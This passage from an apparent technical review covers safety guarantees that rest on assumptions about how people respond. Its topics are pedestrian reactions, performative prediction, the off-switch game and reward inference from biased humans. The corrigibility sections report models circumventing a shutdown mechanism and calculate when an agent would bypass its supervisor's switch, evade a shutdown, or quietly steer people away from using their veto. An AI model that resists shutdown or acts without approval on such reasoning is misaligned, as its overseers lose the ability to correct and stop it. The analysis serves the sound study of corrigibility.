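If the true sensitivity is 2, the same update needs 1.2 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.4 metres, more than the car allowed before the engineers changed anything. The car's radius is now only 1.5 metres, so it has no guarantee. The smallest radius that would have kept the guarantee in this round is about 1.76 metres.

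### Two more assumptions about people

The sensitivity is an assumption about how people will respond, and it is hard to check. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it by assuming that a small change in the car's behaviour changes a person's next step by a proportionally small amount, and adding up the effects over the whole plan. They acknowledge that the result grows exponentially with the length of the plan and can be far too cautious. For example, a deviation that can grow by 10% at each step can grow more than a hundredfold in 50 steps.

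They suggest estimating β from trials instead, by running a range of policies and taking the steepest change observed. With some further assumptions, this gives an upper limit on β at a known level of confidence. This is easy in a simulator, but on a street it would mean trying policies with small radii on real pedestrians before anyone knew whether they were safe.

A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may not have a finite β. If a car approaches slightly more slowly, she may go instead of waiting, and three seconds later she is about four metres from where she would have been. If a difference of 0.01 metres per second in the car's speed can change her decision, β must be at least 400. Few pedestrians are that close to changing their minds at any moment, so a limit on how much the population as a whole shifts would be more plausible. But the proof follows each person's path separately.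 *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which extends the method to controllers that react as they go, also assumes a limit that holds in essentially every case.

The method also needs a starting radius that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider this a natural assumption, since engineers can usually pick a very large one. In a crowd, however, a very large radius brings back the freezing robot problem, and the theorem covers an update only if the planner can find a path that respects the radius. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) likewise starts from a policy assumed to be safe. It also notes that methods for correcting such shifts have been hard to use because they depend on quantities that are difficult to evaluate.

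Frequent updates also weaken the guarantee. The guarantee for each update holds with 95% confidence, so after twenty updates the confidence that all of them held could be as low as 36%. Engineers can require more confidence for each update, but they will need more recordings.

Neither of the paper's case studies involved real people. In one, an equation simulates a pedestrian who drifts at half a metre per second, with some random noise, and moves away from the car more strongly the closer it gets. By design, the predictor ignores this reaction. With the correction, the radius shrank from a cautious start to about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the 90% target. When the researchers remeasured the radius each round without the correction, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds, then recovered as the radius settled. When they measured it only once, the radius was about 0.54 metres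 and coverage was close to zero.

This is good evidence that ignoring people's reactions can invalidate a statistical guarantee. It is weaker evidence that the correction would work on a street, because this pedestrian always backs away from the car and never takes advantage of it.

The other study flew one simulated drone among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1, but no collisions occurred with any method, even those without the correction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had been trained to avoid collisions, so their behaviour shifted little. They set κ to 0.6 here, which satisfies their proof of safety after each update (κ below 1) but not their proof that the radius eventually settles (κ below one third).

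### Waiting for behaviour to settle

Another approach is to keep updating until people's behaviour stops changing. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, look for such a fixed point, where the car's margin produces behaviour that requires the same margin. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, return to correcting each update and extend the method to teams of robots that calculate their margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours.

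| Work | When the guarantee applies | What it assumes about reactions | Who reacted in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | After every update | A limit on how far each path moves per unit of policy change, and a safe starting radius | A simulated pedestrian and simulated drones |
| Binny and Dixit | Once the margin has settled | Reactions weak enough for repeated updates to settle | Simulated vehicles |
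| Cherenson and Panagou | After every update, for each type of robot | A limit on how much errors grow per unit of margin change, and a starting margin that stays safe | Simulated robot teams |

Binny and Dixit prove that the process settles if a change in the margin always changes the measured errors by a smaller amount. Suppose the car widens its margin by 1 metre and, after everyone has reacted, the errors change by half a metre. The next change is then a quarter of a metre, and the process settles. If the errors change by 1.2 metres instead, it may never settle. The car has no safety guarantee while the process is running, and it starts with no margin. In their tests with two vehicles, a car without a margin crashed in 43% of runs, a rate that is acceptable only in simulation.

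Calibrating the margin only once made it far too cautious with two vehicles and too optimistic with three. In the two-vehicle case, the other vehicle left the predicted region 0.3% of the time, against an allowance of 15%, and the car sometimes got stuck. Repeated updates raised the share of successful trips from 90.5% to 96.5%, but collisions rose from none to 0.5% of runs. In the three-vehicle case, where all the vehicles used margins, a single calibration missed 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. Repeated updates reduced this to 11%, or to 7.1% when combined with retraining the predictor.

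The version without retraining met the stopping rule after four rounds, but its margins started to change again when Binny and Dixit let it continue. A company could miss a similar change if it stopped checking once behaviour seemed to have settled.

Cherenson and Panagou can support their sensitivity limits better because they know the equations that govern their robots. For six drones carrying a load, they derived limits of 0.106 and 0.324 for the two types of drone, and every pair of simulated missions they compared stayed below those limits. Coverage reached 99.9% and 96.1%, against a target of 90%. If the algorithm can't find margins that meet all its conditions, it returns to the margins it started with. With people, this would be safe only if they still reacted to those margins as they had at the beginning.

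### Predictions that change what they predict

The general theory of such feedback is called performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduces it with the example of a bank that expects a customer to default, charges her a high interest rate for that reason, and thereby makes default more likely. In the paper's framework, each model θ produces its own population D(θ), the people and outcomes the bank sees once it uses that model.

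A model is performatively stable if no other model would make better predictions about people once they have reacted to it, so retraining it on new data would change nothing. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of all models when each is tested on people who have reacted to that model.

These can be different models. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of riskier and safer customers. The riskier ones default at a rate of 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50%. The safer ones default at a rate of 30%, minus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast falls below 50%. For the riskier group, a forecast of 75% is stable, because 75% of them then default. But a forecast of 83% has a lower squared error, even though only 77% then default, because the higher default rate makes their outcomes easier to predict. The bank predicts better partly by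 making these customers worse off, so a model that predicts people better after they adapt is not necessarily safer for them.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if people react weakly enough. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the population moves when the model changes, and γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the error function (this β is not the sensitivity above). Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. For example, a navigation app might predict a jam on one road. Drivers avoid the road, so there is no jam. The app learns from this and predicts a clear road the next day, and everyone takes it.

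*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, without assuming any limit on how people react, that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches stability as long as their average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how to reach stability with few deployments, since releasing a model often costs far more than collecting data. Its stable result can be a random mixture of models that is stable in its average error. That is useful for a bank or a recommendation system, but it doesn't limit the harm done while the system is learning. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) comes closer to a safety guarantee, because its method keeps a chosen measure of risk under control through each round of recalibration. Its experiments concern credit default.

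Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model produces the same population no matter when the company deploys it. Pedestrians who spend a year learning what a car will do don't fit this assumption, nor do supervisors who grow less attentive or attackers who adapt on purpose.

A stable outcome can also be a bad one. If a car always yields and pedestrians always walk out in front of it, the car predicts their behavior perfectly and retraining changes nothing, but the car never gets through.

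### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

A pedestrian who follows the best-response model crosses only if she is nearly certain that the car will yield, and a car that always stops gives her that certainty. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) argue in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* that something else, such as the chance of a fine, may still discourage her from crossing.

Şahin and colleagues tested how pedestrians respond to automated vehicles in a virtual reality game. The 36 participants delivered pizzas and could earn a little money by jaywalking through a gap in traffic. They jaywalked more often when the next vehicle was automated. In another part of the experiment, they could signal a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. The researchers conclude from both parts that the difference came largely from the lower risk of a crash and had little to do with automation itself.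 Traffic rules and enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of both kinds of vehicle. If that holds on real streets, a car company's safety guarantee may depend partly on how the city polices its crossings.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people each crossed the path of a real vehicle 20 times. The vehicle's software treated each conflict as a series of games of chicken and chose at random whether to slow down, with probabilities taken from the game's equilibrium. A small chance that the vehicle will keep going gives people a reason to yield, which lets the vehicle make progress. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments. This is a poor guide to what would happen on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further back after each loss, which pushed the contest towards an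 even split.

The vehicle's software assumed that people would consider a collision as bad as losing 100 seconds, but a value of 3 seconds best fitted their behaviour. Soni and Fox suggest several reasons, including that the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second and that the model counts a near miss as a collision. The participants also knew that a person on board could stop the vehicle. There were three emergency stops, and all the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

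Soni and Fox needed the operator there to keep the experiment safe, but the operator's presence changed the behaviour they were trying to measure. Carmakers have the same problem when they test new software with a safety driver visible behind the wheel. Some pedestrians may take more risks because they trust the driver to brake, and the recordings won't show how they will act once the driver's seat is empty.

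When a car always yields, pedestrians who exploit this only delay it. The habit becomes dangerous if they also step out in front of the car at the red-light crossing, where safety depends on them waiting.

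## Will a machine accept being switched off by a person who makes mistakes?

A supervisor who catches a system's mistakes can protect people only if the system lets her stop it. An AI agent that edits files and runs commands may be able to get around its off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown mechanism and kept working.

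A system could resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. It can't finish a task once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way for this behaviour to follow from the machine's own calculations. The machine leaves the switch alone because the person holding it probably knows better than the machine does whether it should be switched off. The guarantee therefore depends on a response assumption about how often the person does know better.

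### Why a machine would wait

The off-switch game is an assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine both work for the person's benefit but only the person knows what benefits her. The machine has to learn this from her actions.

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's computers and has found a database that seems to be unused. Deleting it is worth +10 to the supervisor if nobody needs it and −20 if somebody does. The agent puts the chances at 90% and 10%. It has three options:

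- It can delete the database at once, bypassing the switch. The result is worth U, which is either +10 or −20.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the deletion and wait. The supervisor then either approves, for a result of U, or switches the agent off, for a result of 0.

If the supervisor is rational, meaning that she approves good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The proof is short:

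1. When U is positive she approves, and when it is negative she presses the switch. Waiting therefore yields either U or 0, whichever is larger.
2. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0, so neither can do better than waiting for any value of U.
3. Since this is true for every value of U, it is also true on average, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to those values.
4. If the agent thinks that U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. It beats acting in the cases where U is negative, and it beats switching off in the cases where U is positive.

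In the example, acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 and waiting is worth 9. The difference of 2 is the expected harm the supervisor prevents.

This difference shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. An agent that is sure nobody needs the database gains nothing by asking, and it does better to go ahead if there is any chance that the supervisor will press the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent with no uncertainty about the value of its action defers only to a perfectly rational person. An agent that is less certain than its evidence warrants is less useful, so designers can't solve this by making it doubt everything. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the loss of usefulness was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

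The proof assumes that the supervisor knows whether the deletion is good for her, acts on that knowledge, and loses nothing by being asked. It covers only a single decision and assumes the agent's probabilities and values are correct. Later papers change these assumptions, with mixed results on whether the agent still accepts being switched off.

### How many mistakes are too many?

Suppose the supervisor makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the deletion is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

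0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e.

Acting is still worth 7, so the agent waits only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. Above that, it acts without waiting for her because it calculates that this is better for her.

Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard should not show the child a big red off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for such cases by defining the required behaviour relative to particular circumstances.

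"The Off-Switch Game" models the supervisor's mistakes with noisy rationality. In Lu and colleagues' convention, she approves an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)), where a higher β means a more rational person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write U/β instead, so in their paper a β of 0 means a perfectly rational person and a very large β means someone who chooses at random.

If the agent's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is the best option when

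σ² · s > |μ| · P(C).

Here s is the average rate at which the supervisor's chance of approving rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The left-hand side is the value of the information in her choices. The right-hand side is the value her interventions would lose if they were unrelated to U. Deference fails when the agent has little uncertainty about U, or when her choices reveal little about it.

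For a bell curve with the same mean (7) and standard deviation (9) as the database example, the machine stops deferring when β falls below about 0.17. At that point the supervisor would wrongly block about 15% of actions worth +10 but approve only 3% of those worth −20. As with the pedestrian who is reading her phone, the model may overestimate how reliably a distracted supervisor judges actions.

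*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both the bell curve and the noisy-rationality formula, and gives the person separate error rates for good and bad actions. The machine bypasses her when the good she would block outweighs the harm she would prevent. Let f be the share of good deletions that the supervisor blocks, and c the share of bad ones. In the example, the agent loses 9f by waiting for her decision and avoids a loss of 2c, so it waits only if f is less than two ninths of c.

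A supervisor who catches 90% of the bad deletions must therefore block fewer than 20% of the good ones. If she pays no attention and presses the switch at random 5% of the time, she blocks 5% of the good deletions and 5% of the bad ones. Her choices then contain no information about which deletions are bad, so the agent bypasses her, even though she might make few mistakes overall because most deletions are good and she approves most of them.

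Wängberg and colleagues' formula multiplies error rates by average stakes, so it is exact only under the further assumption that the supervisor is equally likely to miss a large harm and a small one. Suppose that 19 out of 20 bad deletions are worth −1 and the other is worth −381, so the average is still −20. A supervisor who catches all the small ones and misses the large one has a catch rate of 95% but prevents only about 5% of the harm.

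### When the machine misjudges the person

The agent can act only on its estimate of the supervisor's error rate. The table shows what happens in the example when that estimate is right and when it is wrong.

| True error rate | Agent's estimate | What the agent does | Average value | Bad deletions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Waits | 8.45 | 5% |
| 5% | 25% | Deletes without asking | 7 | All |
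| 50% | 5% | Waits | 3.5 | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | Deletes without asking | 7 | All |

If an agent overestimates how often a good supervisor makes mistakes, it bypasses a switch that would have stopped 95% of the bad deletions. If it underestimates how often a poor supervisor makes mistakes, it leaves the switch working, but the supervisor stops only half of the bad deletions and also blocks half of the good ones. A test of whether the agent obeys the switch would miss this second problem, because the fault is in the supervisor's catch rate, which takes a separate experiment to measure.

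In the last row, the agent's estimate is correct, but the agent still removes the supervisor from the decision because her interventions would lower the average value from 7 to 3.5. That is a good reason only if the agent is right about the +10, the −20 and the 90%. If it is wrong about any of them, the supervisor, who might have caught the error, can no longer intervene.

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) studies machines with this kind of fault. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the −50 outcome at +54.

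The faulty machine values the gamble at either 2 or 54, both more than 1. It can learn from her instructions which kind of gamble this is, but not that its values are wrong, so it takes the gamble whatever she says. In 5% of cases the fault coincides with the bad outcome, and the average loss of 2.5 is more than the machine can gain in all the other cases together. An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey it, because it would use the same faulty values to decide and would carry on.

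Carey then hard-codes the machine to shut down whenever the person orders it to. The person orders the safe action and, if the machine starts the gamble anyway, orders it to shut down. The person gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty machine can find a way to reach its goal where the switch has no effect, it takes it and the loss returns.

Changing the machine's rewards doesn't reliably fix this either. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working machine shut itself down. If the machine instead receives the reward it would have got by carrying on, it leaves the switch alone when avoiding it would slightly lower its total reward, but avoids it when that would slightly raise the total.

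In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave reply that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. This is true, but an off switch is supposed to work when other parts of the system have failed. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, ideally one engineers can rigorously verify, that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The switch then no longer depends on how the machine assesses the person. Someone still has to notice the problem and press the switch in time, as Uber expected its operator in Tempe to do.

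### The cost of asking and of stopping

Freedman and Gleave also examine a version of the game with more than one round. In this version, a person who switches the machine off loses whatever it would have learned and done later.

Suppose that the supervisor loses future work worth F if she switches off the database agent, but she considers only the deletion in front of her. Even if she judges every deletion perfectly, waiting for her decision is worth 9 + 0.9F and acting without it is worth 7 + F, so the agent bypasses her once F exceeds 20. By its calculation, she would be wrong to give up an agent worth more than 20 to save a database worth 20. The more useful the agent is, the more likely this problem is, unless she can stop a single action without losing the agent.

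Asking also takes the supervisor's time. If each request lowers the payoff by 1, the agent waits only if her error rate is below 1/11, or about 9%, half the earlier limit. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if communication lowers the payoff at all, a machine that is certain of a person's preferences never defers to her, even if she is perfectly rational.

Their result comes from a version of the game in which the person first sends the machine a record of her choices, and the machine uses it to learn her preferences. The machine's uncertainty therefore comes from data, not from the designer. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred to her, but machines that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. This matters in practice because many standard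 neural networks produce only a best estimate.

The learning version also assumes that the person reports her choices honestly and that the machine knows how noisy those choices are. Benavoli and colleagues show that she has no reason to lie in a single round if her choices reflect her real preferences, but they leave repeated play with noisy choices for later work. The second assumption is harder to meet because the noise level is effectively the person's error rate, which the agent in the table got wrong.

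They also criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling a mistaken person as someone who tries to minimise her own benefit. Few people behave like that, but the criticism does not affect the threshold of 2/11. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, and the calculation uses only how often the person chooses it.

### When the machine knows more than the person

The original game assumes that the person has all the information the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption because concern about shutdown is greatest for powerful machines, which may have much private information.

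In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
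|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to judge by her version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On 2.0 it is worth +2, so she approves. The average result is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, which is worth +1 on average, and asks only about modern code. This plan averages 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well. Under it, the assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly the same goal.

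If the assistant could tell her which code it has, it could always wait, and the average would rise to 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can share everything it has observed can always defer without loss. The effects of partial improvements in communication are less predictable, and Garber and colleagues construct cases in which adding one more possible message turns a machine that always waits into one that almost never does.

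Giving the person more information can also make the assistant defer to her less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if she can see only the first digit. If she can see the full version number, it runs one of the two types of code without asking. Her extra knowledge makes a better combination of outcomes possible, but she and the assistant can reach it only if the assistant sometimes acts alone.

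Garber and colleagues also study a person who ignores what she could infer from being asked, for example that the code must be modern. They consider this a more realistic model of human reasoning. Giving her more information can still lead the machine to ask her less. It can also make the result worse for her, which could give the machine a reason to keep her less informed.

Garber and colleagues don't know how common such situations are in practice, and they still assume a single round, no penalty for asking the person and, in their main results, a rational person. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) found cases with two machines in which one becomes more willing to accept supervision as the person becomes less rational.

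### Making the machine wait regardless

All of these machines wait only when they calculate that waiting has the higher expected value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead gives the machine a separate reason to wait. The design has five values: deferring to the person, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that the safety values take priority whenever they conflict with the task.

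For deference, the machine scores +1 if it waits and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. In the database example, the machine gains most from bypassing the supervisor if she is always wrong, because waiting is then worth −2 and acting 7, a difference of 9. The deference scores differ by 2, so if the other three values are equal, a weight above 4.5 on deference makes the machine wait whatever her error rate. Nayebi proves that the full design makes the machine defer for any error rate and however the information is divided between person and machine, so deference no longer depends on an assumption about how the person will respond.

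Benavoli and colleagues similarly argue that, for machines that might evade shutdown, a shutdown instruction should take absolute priority over other tasks. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for changing any goal into one that leads a machine to accept shutdown. It points out that the off-switch game requires a machine that already tries to maximise a person's benefit, and that building one is a difficult open problem.

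Nayebi proves that a fully corrigible machine can still do harm on average, and that a machine can be beneficial without being corrigible. To show that the design benefits people, Nayebi needs two more assumptions. One is that shutting down is not itself harmful. The other, called Vigilance, is that the person presses the switch whenever, given what she knows, she should expect the action to be worse than shutdown. Vigilance is a strong assumption about how people respond. The database supervisor violates it if she approves even one deletion that she should have expected to do harm, although waiting remains beneficial on average until her error rate reaches 9/11, or about 82%.

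Nayebi extends the result to several rounds and to values that the machine has learned imperfectly. The bound on safety violations still holds, but the conditions for the guarantee of benefit become very hard to meet. The expected task value in every round without a violation must be at least B, the most that any action can be worth. Even if every such round achieved this maximum, the formula would allow no learning error.

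A machine might also influence how vigilant the person is. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a machine that treats its goal as settled, and sees no value in being corrected, benefits if people use their veto less. It could reduce their use of the veto without harming anyone, for example by making itself indispensable. Nayebi's truthfulness value would stop such a machine from lying to its supervisor. In the one-round version, however, this value depends only on whether each statement is true, so the machine could omit an inconvenient fact and still get the maximum score.

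A rule that always hands the decision to the person is most dangerous when the stakes are high. Suppose that deleting a database that somebody needs is worth −1,000 instead of −20, and the supervisor errs 20% of the time. Deleting a database without asking is then worth −91 on average, waiting for her decision is worth −12.8, and switching off is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agent would switch itself off if it were given her error rate. In the one-round version of Nayebi's design, the agent would ask her anyway, and she would approve one in five deletions of databases that somebody needs.

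## How far do errors in human judgement carry into a trained system?

The off-switch game is about a person correcting a finished machine. Mistakes people make while helping to train a machine can spread further, because every copy may repeat them.

Developers can train a system on what people do or on people's verdicts about what the system does. Either way, they need a model of how the behaviour or the verdicts relate to what people want. An error in that model can disappear during training, carry over at about its original size, or grow. The outcome often depends less on how many mistakes people make than on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

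### Inferring what people want from what they do

It is hard to write down everything a person wants, so engineers sometimes have a machine infer it from her behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) · P(goal)

The human model supplies P(behaviour | goal), and it is usually noisy rationality.

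Suppose a household assistant learns to plan a woman's evenings from a record of her choices. Each evening she either watches television, which is worth 2 to her, or exercises, which is worth 5 but pays off weeks later. She gives later benefits only 30% of their proper weight, so exercise feels worth 1.5 when she decides. If her rationality parameter β is 2, the probability that she exercises on a given evening is 1 / (1 + exp(2 × 0.5)), or 27%.

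The assistant has the correct β and value of television, but it assumes that she gives later benefits their full weight. A person who did so would exercise 27% of the time if exercise were worth 1.5 to her, so the assistant infers that value and plans television every night. She now gets 2 per evening, down from an average of 2.8 when she chose for herself. A longer record of her choices would make the assistant more confident in the same wrong value.

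| Weight the assistant thinks she gives later benefits | Value of exercise it infers | What it plans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | Television |
| 50% | 3 | Exercise |
| 30% (correct) | 5 | Exercise |
| 10% | 15 | Exercise |

Every row predicts that she will exercise on 27% of evenings, so watching her make this choice can't show which row is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns what she wants into what she does. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that turns one into the other. The woman might even dislike television more than exercise and be bad at avoiding what she dislikes. Their proof assumes that the machine can already predict her behaviour perfectly, so more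 data would not help. They also show that whatever the machine then does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails when inferring what a person wants from her behaviour. One of the simplest explanations is that she wants exactly what she does, and another is that she wants nothing and acts by rote. An explanation that includes her real biases is longer because it has to describe them. And if that explanation is correct, another of about the same length says that she wants the exact opposite and acts against her own wants. They acknowledge that the argument depends on how one measures simplicity, but it holds for any measure they consider reasonable.

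The machine therefore needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's goals or biases that observation can't supply. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. The result still allows learning from behaviour, because every practical method already makes such an assumption, but the assumption needs support from somewhere other than the behaviour.

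### How wrong can the human model be?

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, and a small error in the model can cause a large error in the goal a machine infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this for continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel to any angle, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of recorded actions and any human model, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but whose goal the machine infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

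The construction places the bias in the recorded actions themselves. Suppose the recording shows a driver turning the wheel by 12.3456789 degrees. The constructed driver is vastly more likely to choose that exact angle if she has one particular goal. The bias affects such a narrow range of angles that it barely changes her overall behaviour, but that range contains all the data the machine was given. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since real biases don't line up with the data in this way.

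Under two further conditions, they prove a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2 / c) · D

D measures how far the person's behaviour differs from what the model predicts for someone with her goal, averaged over the situations she gets into. The first condition is that enough data from a correctly modelled person would identify a single goal. The second is strong log-concavity, meaning the probability of the observed behaviour falls off steadily as the assumed goal moves away from the best fit. The constant c measures how steeply it falls. Roughly, the second condition requires that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better never leads her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues show that this condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

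The bound on the squared error is proportional to D, so a model with a D one hundredth as large has a maximum error one tenth as large. But the bound can be too loose to use. For the woman choosing between exercise and television, if exercise can be worth anything from 0 to 5, the bound allows an estimate more than 25 away from the truth. A rational person would exercise on 99.8% of evenings if they valued exercise at 5, and on 99.3% if they valued it at 4.5. Behaviour differs so little between values in that range that c is tiny. D also can't be calculated without already knowing the woman's true goal, because it measures the difference between her behaviour and what the model predicts for that goal.

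Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a machine's model of human behaviour affect what it infers, first with simulated biases and then with people. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the machine had to infer where the pad was. The volunteers misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the volunteers' combined play and treated it as the true model of human play. As they moved the machine's model in steps from near-perfect play towards this program, the error in the inferred position fell.

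This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The goal was a single number that the experimenters knew, and each improved model was a mixture of the old model and the correct answer. A team that revises its model without knowing the answer may fix one bias and introduce another. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

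Getting the type of bias right seems to matter more than getting its exact size right. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When the machine treated them as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. When it assumed the right bias but the wrong strength, it usually did much better. The table above shows the same pattern. Any estimate below 75% for the weight the woman puts on later benefits gives the right plan, even though most such estimates give the wrong value for exercise.

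Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about her goals than a rational one, if the machine models her correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible goals, the drivers who planned furthest ahead merged in much the same way whatever their goal. The most short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The short-sighted drivers' behaviour supplied about half the information needed to tell the four goals apart, while the far-sighted drivers' behaviour supplied almost none.

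All of this evidence comes from simulations because of a problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann. To check an inference about a real person, the experimenters would need to know what she wants, which they could not learn without making assumptions about her biases.

### Options the person never considered

A machine can also be wrong about which options a person chose from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

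Freedman and colleagues used small grid worlds to simulate several ways a robot can be wrong about which options a person considered. If the best option is on both the person's actual list and the list the robot assumes, she would choose it from either. In that case, a robot that assumes too many options does slightly better on average than one with the correct list, and a robot that assumes too few does worse by the same small amount.

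Results were worst when the person never considered the best option and her list of options and the robot's each included some that the other lacked. The average loss was then about nine times as large as when the robot's list included everything she had considered. In one case, the simulated person knew of only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot's list included that route and several shorter ones with less lava, so it inferred that she wanted to spend as long as possible in lava, when she actually wanted to avoid it.

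Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, which makes this extreme case less likely. But that doesn't help in the shopper example, where the robot wrongly included a packet she hadn't seen.

### Random and systematic errors in verdicts

Most developers of chatbots and AI agents rely more on asking people, or other AI systems, to grade the system's output than on watching people act. Training then makes highly graded answers more likely. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that developers depend on human judgement at every stage of this process, although researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of that judgement.

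Two hypothetical judges each choose between a true and a false answer to many questions. The first is careless and picks the false answer 30% of the time, at random. The second is careful and errs only 1% of the time on 95% of the questions. The other 5% involve a misconception she holds, and on those she picks the false answer 60% of the time, so her overall error rate is about 4%.

The careless judge trains the better system. On every question, she picks the true answer more often than the false one, and with 100 verdicts per question the majority is wrong on fewer than one question in 10,000. A system that learns to get the best average grade will therefore give true answers. Trained the same way on the careful judge's verdicts, a system gives the false answer on one question in twenty. More training makes it more reliably wrong on those questions, because it learns to give the false answer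 nearly 100% of the time when the judge prefers that answer only 60% of the time.

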